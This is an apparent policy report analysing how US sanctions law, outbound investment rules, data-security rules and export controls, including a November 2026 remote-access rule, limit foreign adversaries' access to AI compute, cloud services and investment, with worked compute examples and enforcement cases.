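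The rule bans some investments and requires investors to notify Treasury of others. Whether an AI investment is banned or must be reported depends on what the Chinese company's system is for, how much compute was used to train it, and whether the company is on certain government lists.

| The Chinese company develops an AI system that... | Result |
|---|---|
| took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Banned |
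| took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| is exclusively for, or that the company intends for, military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Banned at any size |
| took more than 10²³ operations to train, but meets none of the conditions above | Notice to Treasury |
| the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trial break-ins) or controlling robots | Notice to Treasury at any size, unless banned above |

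An investment that would otherwise need only a notice is banned if the company receiving it is on the Entity List, Treasury's securities list or one of several other lists. For these companies, the ban in effect starts at 10²³ operations.

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou trains a general-purpose model on 5,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁸ in total. The training run would pass 10²³ operations after 14 hours and 10²⁵ after 58 days.

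If the run stopped after 30 days, it would have used about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An American venture fund could then buy a tenth of the start-up for $20 million, as long as it notified Treasury within 30 days of completing the purchase. If the run lasted 60 days, it would use about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations and the purchase would be illegal. The purchase would also be illegal after 30 days if the training data were mainly genetic sequences, because the run would have passed 10²⁴ operations on the sixth day.

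Some important models fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion weights active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. If compute were the only test, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek by filing a notice. The rule directs Treasury to reassess the thresholds periodically.

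#### What investors have to do

The rule applies to buying shares, making loans that carry ownership-like rights, forming joint ventures, setting up new operations in China and acquiring some stakes in foreign investment funds. A Singapore company counts as Chinese if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. Americans must try to prevent foreign companies they control from making banned investments. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve a banned investment, but can comply by staying out of the negotiations and the decision.

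The rule's list of covered transactions does not include renting out computing power. An American cloud company could sell a Chinese developer all the capacity for a 10²⁵-operation run without notifying Treasury under this rule, but it would need to comply if it took shares in the developer as payment.

Publicly traded securities are generally exempt, unless the investor gains rights beyond those of an ordinary minority shareholder. This leaves a gap between the two investment measures. An American can buy shares on the Hong Kong exchange in a company that trains very large models, provided Treasury has not put the company on its securities list, but may not invest in an identical company that is still private.

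Treasury does not approve deals in advance. *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, explains that investors cannot ask for an advisory opinion either, so they have to do their own checks. They are liable if they knew, or could have found out through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", that the target's work fell under the rule. Treasury will consider which questions they asked, whether they sought guarantees in the contract and whether they ignored evasive answers. Investors can apply for a national interest exemption to make a banned investment.

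This arrangement is cheap to run. Treasury expected about 318 potentially covered transactions a year and direct costs to investors of $4.2 million to $9.2 million. Its weakness is that training compute is hard to check from outside, so an investor may have only a start-up's word for how long its chips ran. Violations are subject to IEEPA's penalties, and Treasury can also force an investor to sell.

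### Bulk data and cloud vendors

Executive Order 14117, of February 28, 2024, extended the 2019 supply-chain emergency to cover foreign access to Americans' sensitive data. The Justice Department's rule under the order took effect on April 8, 2025, and most of its auditing and record-keeping duties took effect that October. The rule applies to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people tied to them, which the department calls "covered persons."

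The rule generally applies once a transaction involves data on more than a set number of Americans within 12 months:

- 100 people for human genomic data
- 1,000 people for biometric identifiers and some other biological data, or 1,000 devices for precise location
- 10,000 people for health or financial data
- 100,000 people for combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers

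The rule sets no minimum for certain data about government personnel and sensitive government sites. It bans Americans outright from selling or licensing data above these thresholds to a covered person. It also bans most dealings that would give a covered person access to bulk genomic data.

Cloud contracts usually fall into a more lenient category. The Justice Department defines a vendor agreement as any arrangement, other than employment, to provide goods or services for payment, expressly including cloud computing. Such agreements are "restricted", meaning the parties may proceed if they meet federal security requirements. For example, an American health app could store its users' records with a Chinese cloud company if it used measures such as encryption and access controls to keep the company from reading them.

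The rule protects data about Americans, so a cloud customer's nationality matters only if the customer would gain access to such data. A Chinese developer that rents American servers and trains a model on its own Chinese text does not trigger it. In one of the Justice Department's examples, however, an American company's chatbot was trained on bulk health records and can reproduce them in its answers. If the company knowingly sells access to customers in China, it is making a prohibited transfer of data.

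### What Congress has put into statute

Congress has since written parts of this system into ordinary law. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act was part of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. It places the investment program within the Defense Production Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. *Outbound investment rules expanded*, by the law firm Reed Smith, lists Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela as additional countries of concern. The act also covers a broader range of technologies.

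The existing rule and its compute thresholds stay in force until Treasury issues new regulations, which are due within 450 days of signature, by March 13, 2027. The law expires after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026), an article on Military.com.

HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) emphasizes that the program now has express statutory authority. An investor who challenged it in court could no longer argue that Congress never approved it. The program should also survive if a President let the 2023 emergency lapse.

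In April 2024, Congress passed a law that prohibits data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries or companies they control. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law, which does not depend on a national emergency. The Justice Department's broader data rule and the ban on trading listed companies' securities still depend on IEEPA.

Casey and colleagues note that Congress has also directed the President to use IEEPA many times. One example is the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (US Congress, 2023), which became law on January 5, 2023. It requires the President to report every year on foreign persons who have knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to the United States. The report must also cover companies that supported the theft.

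The President must then impose at least five of 12 sanctions on each foreign company in the report, unless he waives them in the national interest. The options include a full IEEPA freeze, adding the company to the Entity List and banning Americans from investing significant amounts in it. For individuals, the freeze is mandatory. The law lets the President use IEEPA's powers to carry this out and does not mention declaring an emergency, so he probably doesn't have to declare one. The law expires in January 2030.

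### Action against Chinese AI companies in 2026

The State Department first used the trade-secrets law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). In the second case, on October 19, 2026, the department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a Chinese start-up that made software for training AI models, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three affiliates.

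In January 2026, a jury convicted Zhisuan's founder, former Google software engineer Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The State Department sanctioned MiraclePlus for giving Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and complained that it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

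The sanctions seem to be less than a full asset freeze. Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Treasury placed the five on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List. Treasury normally uses that list for companies whose property it has not blocked. Americans may not buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt. The case shows that the government can sanction an AI start-up and its alleged backers together. But the legal ground was theft, so a Chinese company that built a dangerous model with its own research would not meet the law's conditions.

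China responded within a week. On October 26, its commerce ministry proposed rules that would let the ministry ban foreign companies from trade and new investment in China if it found they had infringed Chinese trade secrets. The law firm Steptoe described the draft in its weekly newsletter, *Sanctions Update* (2026).

#### The threat over distillation

The administration has also threatened sanctions over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In April 2026, it promised to act against foreign companies that exploit American models, singling out China (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). On July 22, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft (Güldoğan, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions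 for AI intellectual property theft*, 2026).

Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, is a possible target. The White House has accused it of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create its Kimi K3 model, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. As of early December 2026, the White House does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot.

Distillation is harder to treat as theft than Ding's conduct. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files, whereas a company that distills a model collects answers that the developer sells to customers. A trade secret has to be secret, so the government would probably need to show that the answers revealed something hidden about the model, or that the company gained access by fraud. The President could avoid that argument by declaring a new emergency over distillation and setting his own criteria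 for sanctions.

Other recent measures against Chinese AI companies did not use IEEPA. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, a restriction on government purchasing. Steptoe noted that the order also covers AI tools built on DeepSeek's open-source code. On November 23, Commerce added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List, which bars the subsidiary from buying AI chips without a license. Alibaba called the decision erroneous.

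### Have the measures worked?

There is little direct evidence that the investment and data measures have slowed Chinese AI. Treasury did not quantify the security benefits of its investment rule, and it acknowledged that investors from other countries might replace American ones. American venture investment in China had also fallen before the rule existed, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to data from the company PitchBook that Reuters cited in August 2023. Low investment since the rule took effect in January 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that the rule caused it.

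The securities ban changed who owned the shares more than it deprived companies of money. The New York Stock Exchange delisted China's three big telecom companies in January 2021 because of the first order, and two of them later sold new shares in Shanghai. SenseTime found enough buyers for its shares without Americans. A smaller company that depended on foreign investors might have suffered more.

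Chinese developers have continued to advance, and Semafor reports that Kimi K3's capabilities triggered a sell-off in American technology shares. Their progress is weak evidence against the IEEPA measures, which did little to restrict their access to computing power. ZTE's near-collapse in 2018 suggests that an American ban hurts most when a company cannot find another supplier. Developers can replace money fairly easily, but large clusters of the most advanced AI chips are much harder to find outside American control.

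## Has IEEPA already cut customers off from cloud services?

Yes, Treasury has used IEEPA to cut customers off in two ways. It banned certain computing services for everyone located in Russia, in 2022 and again in 2024. It has also designated specific people and companies, and American cloud providers must stop serving them altogether. None of these measures targeted AI training. Commerce tried in 2020 to stop American companies from hosting TikTok, but courts blocked that ban before it took effect.

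| Measure | Legal basis | What it stopped | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing ban, September 2022 | Order 14071 (Russia) | Quantum computing services to anyone located in Russia | 30 days |
| IT and software ban, June 2024 | Order 14071 (Russia) | IT consulting, and cloud and support services for some business and design software, to anyone located in Russia | 92 days |
| Designation of Integrity Technology Group, January 2025 | Order 13694 (cyber) | Almost all dealings with one Chinese company | None |
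| Designation of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, February 2025 | Order 14203 | Almost all dealings with one person | None |
| Designation of Funnull, May 2025 | Order 13694 (cyber) | Almost all dealings with a company in the Philippines and its administrator | None |

### The 2024 software ban on Russia

President Biden signed Executive Order 14071 in April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. It prohibits Americans from supplying people in Russia with "any category of services" that the Treasury Secretary selects after consulting the State Department. OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) identifies IEEPA as a basis for the order. Treasury can extend the ban to more services without a new emergency declaration or presidential signature, because OFAC's director only has to sign a short determination naming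 them.

OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071*, dated June 12, 2024, covers two groups of services:

- IT consultancy and design, such as advising a company on its systems or writing custom software for it
- technical support and cloud services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software

OFAC's guidance defines both kinds of software by example. Enterprise management software includes programs for resource planning, customer relations, supply chains and project management. Design and manufacturing software includes computer-aided design. Treasury wanted to disrupt the Russian defense industry's reliance on Western IT systems, but the ban applies to ordinary businesses too.

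OFAC's definition of cloud-based services includes delivering software over the internet, as with a subscription to an online program, but does not mention renting out processing power. The cloud ban also applies only to services for the listed software. A Russian company that rented blank machines from an American provider and used its own code to train an AI model on them would therefore seem to fall outside the determination, although other sanctions or export controls might still stop the contract.

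Under the guidance, an American company may not sell a Russian company a subscription to online resource-planning software, or even send it a patch for its design software. Online systems for health records are still allowed, as are internet access, domain name services, virtual private networks (VPNs) and free web applications such as email and spreadsheets.

OFAC excluded three kinds of service:

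- any service to an entity in Russia that a US person owns or controls
- any service for winding down or selling an entity in Russia that no Russian person owns or controls
- any service for software that Commerce allows Americans to export to Russia

The exclusion for American-owned entities lets an American company support the staff of its Russian subsidiary, but not people in Russia whom it employs directly, as Locke Lord's *OFAC Issues FAQs for IT and Software Services* explains.

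The ban depends on the customer's location, not its ownership. A Russian-owned company in another country can still buy the listed services if it doesn't pass them on to anyone in Russia. OFAC counts a sale as an indirect export when someone in Russia ultimately receives the benefit. In one of its examples, an American consulting firm supplies software to a Russian company's foreign subsidiary, and the parent's employees use it and call the firm for help. A training run would be a harder case, because a subsidiary in Dubai could train a model on American machines and send the weights to Moscow without anyone in Russia logging in.

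The ban took effect on September 12, 2024. Commerce's export controls on the software itself followed four days later, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S., UK, and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024).

### What happened to Russian customers

The deadline passed almost unnoticed, according to *New US sanctions hit mid-tier online providers*, an article by the independent Russian news outlet The Bell. Companies had begun to act well before then. Three days after the announcement, the workplace messaging service Slack started warning Russian users about suspensions. The Bell found that more than a dozen well-known platforms left Russia, including the website builder Wix, the collaboration service Miro and Recraft, an AI tool for designers.

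The largest providers withdrew less. Google closed BigQuery, its cloud service for analyzing large datasets, to the Russian market but kept many other services running. Microsoft began disabling cloud subscriptions for certain Russian companies but not for individual users, according to IntelliNews' *Russian IT sector hit by latest round of US sanctions*.

The Bell attributes much of the exodus to over-compliance, in which companies cut off customers they could legally serve. Some blocked anyone who had ever paid with a Russian bank card, even if they now lived elsewhere. That went beyond the determination, which covers only people located in Russia.

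Other departures are harder to classify. Notion, a note-taking and planning app, cited the sanctions when it announced that it would suspend service in Russia, according to The Record's *Productivity app Notion to exit Russia, citing US sanctions*. Many customers use Notion to manage projects, and OFAC's list of enterprise management software includes project management. Notion therefore had reasonable legal concerns about its paid subscriptions, though it might have been able to keep offering a free version.

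Notion and Miro had helped thousands of small Russian businesses, most of which had no connection to the war. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the ban hindered arms makers, its intended target.

### The quantum computing ban

The closest precedent for denying a kind of computing is OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (2022), which bars Americans from supplying quantum computing services to anyone located in Russia. OFAC issued it on September 15, and it took effect on October 15. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to work on some problems that ordinary computers handle badly.

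OFAC's definition, which Baker McKenzie quotes, includes "infrastructure, web hosting, or data processing services" related to quantum computing, so it covers renting out time on a machine as well as selling software. Its exclusions for American-owned entities and wind-downs are the same as in the 2024 ban.

The ban probably cut off few paying customers, because quantum computers had little commercial use in 2022. It is better evidence that Treasury can write a ban on a type of computing than that such a ban works.

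### What designation does to a cloud account

A cloud provider whose customer is designated must end the service, freeze any prepaid balance, and report the blocked property to OFAC within ten business days. The provider would probably need a license even to return the customer's stored files. It has the same duties when the customer is a company in which blocked persons together own at least 50 percent, even if OFAC has not named that company.

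On January 3, 2025, OFAC sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, saying that the Chinese state-sponsored hacking group Flax Typhoon had used its infrastructure to break into American networks. The Justice Department had already accused the company of controlling a network of more than 200,000 hacked devices, such as home routers and cameras. An operator that takes over other people's devices has less need to rent servers, so losing access to American cloud providers would have done it little harm.

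Funnull depended on cloud providers much more. The Philippines-based company supplied infrastructure for hundreds of thousands of websites used in "pig butchering", a fraud in which scammers win a victim's trust and then steal money through a fake cryptocurrency investment. OFAC designated Funnull and its Chinese administrator, Liu Lizhi, on May 29, 2025.

Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies around the world and sold them to criminals, according to MLex's *Philippines company sanctioned by US for facilitating cyber scams* (2025), which summarizes Treasury's statement. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had reported in January that Funnull ran a content delivery network for criminals who wanted to route their traffic through American providers. This made scam sites look respectable because their traffic came from the same companies that host banks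 and retailers. *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN, FBI Issues Advisory*, by Silent Push, whose researchers exposed the network, calls the practice "infrastructure laundering."

The addresses included more than 1,200 from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Amazon said that Funnull had obtained its capacity by fraud and never paid for it, and that Amazon had suspended the accounts it knew about. The case illustrates the reseller problem that the 2021 cloud order was meant to solve.

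About five weeks after the designation, Liu still had accounts at several American companies, including Facebook, GitHub and PayPal.

### The prosecutor's email

On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which declared an emergency over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and allies such as Israel. The order blocked the property of Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor. Americans who worked with him have challenged the order in court on free-speech grounds.

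In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services".

The two versions of events conflict less than they first appear to. Microsoft denied cutting off the court but did not deny that Khan had lost his account. Its wording leaves open whether Microsoft disconnected him, the court did so itself, or the court acted because Microsoft would otherwise have had to.

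Khan's account belonged to an organization that the United States had not sanctioned. A provider in that position can either remove the sanctioned user or risk a violation by continuing to serve him through his employer. The same problem could arise at an AI laboratory if OFAC designated its chief scientist. The laboratory's cloud provider might keep the contract but insist that the scientist lose access to the machines.

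In October 2025, the court was reported to be replacing Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German open-source package, to reduce its reliance on American software.

### What stays open to people in Iran

For Russia, OFAC banned specific online services and left most legal. Its Iran rules prohibit nearly all services but allow some through a general license for communications.

The license initially covered free services for personal communication in March 2010, according to OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024). OFAC added paid services in 2013. In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, it dropped the word "personal" and expressly authorized cloud services that support communication or any other permitted transaction. OFAC wrote the license into its regulations on May 17, 2024.

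People in Iran may use American email, video calls, social media, online games and automated translation. An American cloud company may host a foreign customer's VPN that Iranians use to get around censorship. Under its Iran guidance, OFAC requires the cloud company to check the information it has in the ordinary course of business, but does not generally expect it to investigate each end user. But if the foreign customer supplies payroll software to Iran, the cloud company has to consider whether supporting that customer is illegal.

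The license does not cover web hosting for businesses located in Iran. The Iranian government may use only services that are free and open to the public.

OFAC's Iran rules do not specify whether "cloud-based services" include rented machines. Its guidance on Cuba uses the same phrase and includes virtual machines and infrastructure as a service. *OFAC cuba FAQ 785* (2024), a commentary on that guidance, argues that this has significant implications for the Iran license. Even if the Iran license covers rented machines, they would have to support communication or another permitted activity. An Iranian developer training a translation model could at least argue that the machine meets this condition, but the argument would be much weaker for a general-purpose model.

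OFAC did limit computing power in the hardware part of the license. Since June 17, 2024, Americans may not use the license to send Iran a laptop, tablet or personal computer rated above one "weighted teraflop", roughly a trillion high-precision calculations a second after adjusting for processor type. OFAC was concerned that buyers could connect many of these machines to make a powerful computer. The Federal Register's *Publication of the List of Services, Software, and Hardware Incident to Communications* (2024) lists all the permitted items. Sanctions officials rarely regulate computing power, and this cap applies only to devices shipped or carried to Iran, not to how much capacity an Iranian can use online.

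The communications license appears to remain in effect after this year's tightening of Iran sanctions. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026), announced on August 24, suspended five other licenses, including one for online university courses, and gave people until September 8 to wind down their dealings.

It has become harder to get approval for activities that the remaining licenses don't cover. On September 10, OFAC adopted a presumption that it would deny applications for specific licenses involving Iran, with some exceptions, according to Mondaq's *US Government Announces New Iran Sanctions Measures*. Treasury can now sanction foreign companies for significant dealings with Iran's technology sector, even when no American is involved. A cloud provider in Asia that took on an Iranian developer could therefore lose access to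 American suppliers and banks.

### Speed, over-compliance and evasion

OFAC chose to give Russian customers 30 or 92 days' notice, presumably so that companies could wind down ordinary business. IEEPA did not require those periods. Similar notice could defeat a ban on AI training. A customer could start the 58-day run described earlier on the day a 92-day notice was issued and finish more than a month before the ban began. A 30-day notice would leave time for about half of the run.

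A designation avoids that delay, but the customer has to meet the criteria in an existing order, and neither the cyber order nor the Russian software ban depends on how much compute a customer uses. A sudden order about AI training would need a new test, and providers would have to apply it without the months of guidance that preceded the 2024 ban.

Unclear wording would probably lead some providers to cut off too many customers. The Bell points out that internet giants can afford specialist sanctions lawyers, so they run less risk than start-ups in serving doubtful customers. Such companies own most of the largest AI clusters, so over-compliance might be less common than it was among small software firms in 2024. But a small AI cloud company that rents its chips from a larger one could drop all its foreign customers rather than work out which ones the order covered.

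Evasion is a more serious weakness, because a designated company can keep operating under another name. On July 1, 2025, OFAC designated Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company that served ransomware gangs. Aeza then moved some of its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, and OFAC did not designate Hypercore until November 19, 141 days after it designated Aeza. If a front company rented a large AI cluster for that long, it could complete the 58-day training run twice.

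## What do export controls cover, and what do they leave to IEEPA?

Export controls cover the sale of advanced AI chips abroad and, since November 19, 2026, what overseas data centers do with those chips. They leave a large gap inside the United States. A supplier now needs a license to rent a large AI cluster in Malaysia to a Chinese company, but export law does not generally stop that company from renting a similar cluster in Virginia. IEEPA is the main existing power the government could use to block the Virginia rental.

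### Why renting compute was not an export

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) applies to items, meaning goods, software and technology. A person exports by sending an item out of the United States or by releasing technology to a foreign person there. A foreign customer who rents an American computer receives only the results of its calculations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted this reasoning in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the bureau's guidance that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS treated hosted software similarly. A company could let foreigners use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and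 did not receive code, a license key or controlled technology.

This advice mattered little until BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to shipments anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. Chinese developers could no longer lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers. Smugglers probably also took some of the chips on to China.

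In May 2025, BIS responded by warning that supplying chips or services to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag obliges an exporter to ask more questions, but the warning did not make ordinary commercial rental illegal.

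### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would settle the matter by expanding ECRA so that Commerce could restrict foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the bill is meant to bring some foreign use of computers hosted in the United States under export controls, and providers would have to do more to identify their customers. If the bill became law, Commerce could require a license for remote use of the cluster in Virginia.

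Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, as sponsors and cosponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519. The bill had not become law by November 18, 2026, when WilmerHale reviewed its progress. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it and the House will have to vote on it again.

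### The November 2026 rule

On November 15, without waiting for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, meaning it takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence" for AI throughout, a term that a recent executive order adopted.

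The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is unusual in describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

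Its central provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center if it knows that the data center provides or will provide more than a set amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is covered, for example.

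#### The threshold

BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review, not BIS, converted the threshold into an equivalent amount of hardware.

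| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of large AI developers. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for the start-up in Hangzhou, the cluster would take about 382 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the size at which Treasury bans American investment. It could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about 126 days. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy more than twice as much computing power, 26.9 million TPP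 a year, without a license.

As worded, the threshold also appears to apply to the combined compute that a data center supplies to all its covered customers. Eight Chinese start-ups that each rented 100 H100s from the same operator would together exceed it, although none could train a very large model quickly.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among several buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" as one if digital links let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". Three linked sites that each provided 300 H100s to Chinese customers would have a combined TPP of 14.2 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the capacity they rent to covered customers separate from the rest.

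#### Who needs a license

The duty falls first on whoever ships the chips, but it continues after they arrive. If a data center in Malaysia buys 2,000 chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change as a transfer within Malaysia. The operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centers that American companies operate abroad.

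License exceptions, which normally allow some shipments without an application, are unavailable unless BIS provides otherwise. BIS will decide applications case by case. Foreign server makers also cannot rely on the usual allowance for products that contain only a small share of American parts.

To show that it did not know about a forbidden use, a seller must obtain information on how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers shipping without a license must warn the recipient that switching to the restricted use later would require one.

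The controls also cover indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to a passage about data centers whose customers are not from a covered country but train models for a company that is, help it train them, or supply models to it. A seller might therefore have to learn what a Japanese software firm plans to do with a model it trains on rented chips in Thailand. Few sellers are likely to have that information today.

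#### Existing services and the 90-day deadline

A data center that was already providing a significant volume of compute to covered companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue doing so. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions".

The 90-day deadline gives operators time to apply, but it also gives their customers time to finish work in progress. The 58-day training run described earlier would fit within it. BIS may consider some of these services to have been illegal all along, because it now interprets its 2023 restriction on shipments "for an entity" in China to include some rentals. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau claims the restriction always applied when a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, meaning it used more than half of the compute. Companies that broke the restriction "should submit a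 voluntary self disclosure".

That interpretation could cover data centers below the new threshold. If an operator imported 600 H100s for a site where a Chinese company would use 400 of them, the company's share would be only 6.3 million TPP. But it would be two-thirds of the site's capacity, so the shipment would have needed a license.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and companies have a fair defense. The 2023 restriction did not expressly mention rental, and in its May 2025 warning BIS treated training for Chinese companies as a reason for suspicion. If BIS already believed that serving mainly Chinese companies required a license, it could have said so then.

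#### Recommender systems and the five countries

The rule does not apply when the data center provides compute exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which products an online store displays. The exporter must file a report to use this exception. The exception does not cover any system that generates new text, images, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Chinese video app could rent chips in Singapore under this exception to rank its clips, but not to run a chatbot.

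The exception will be hard to police. The same chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next.

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Commerce can add other countries. This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter sends BIS monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. An American company that receives chips in Malaysia under this exclusion would still need a license to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers.

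Commerce has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences include import restrictions and wider license requirements.

### Does ECRA authorize the rule?

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The argument is strongest for new shipments. A chip that leaves California for Malaysia is plainly an export, and Commerce has long based some export license requirements on how the buyer will use the item. A condition that the buyer not rent the chip to a Chinese developer looks much like other limits on use.

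The argument is weaker once the chip has arrived. ECRA covers "in-country" transfers, which it defines as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS can argue that an operator changes the end use when it starts serving a Chinese developer. An operator could reply that it still possesses the chip and uses it to sell computing services, so only the customer has changed. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, because it would regulate both chip exports and a service that foreign companies provide.

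Existing services are the hardest case for BIS. A data center that served Chinese customers before November 19 and continues unchanged has altered neither the use nor the user of its chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the required license would lift. In practice, BIS may not need a specific prohibition, because it can refuse to let the operator buy more chips, and few operators could stay competitive without them.

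Opponents can also cite the bureau's own conduct. BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations, and WilmerHale reports that the bureau had advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority. Neither point is conclusive, because an agency can change its interpretation of a statute and may support a bill simply to remove doubt. The old advice also concerned the service itself, whereas most of the new rule regulates the hardware used to supply it. Legal 500 concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

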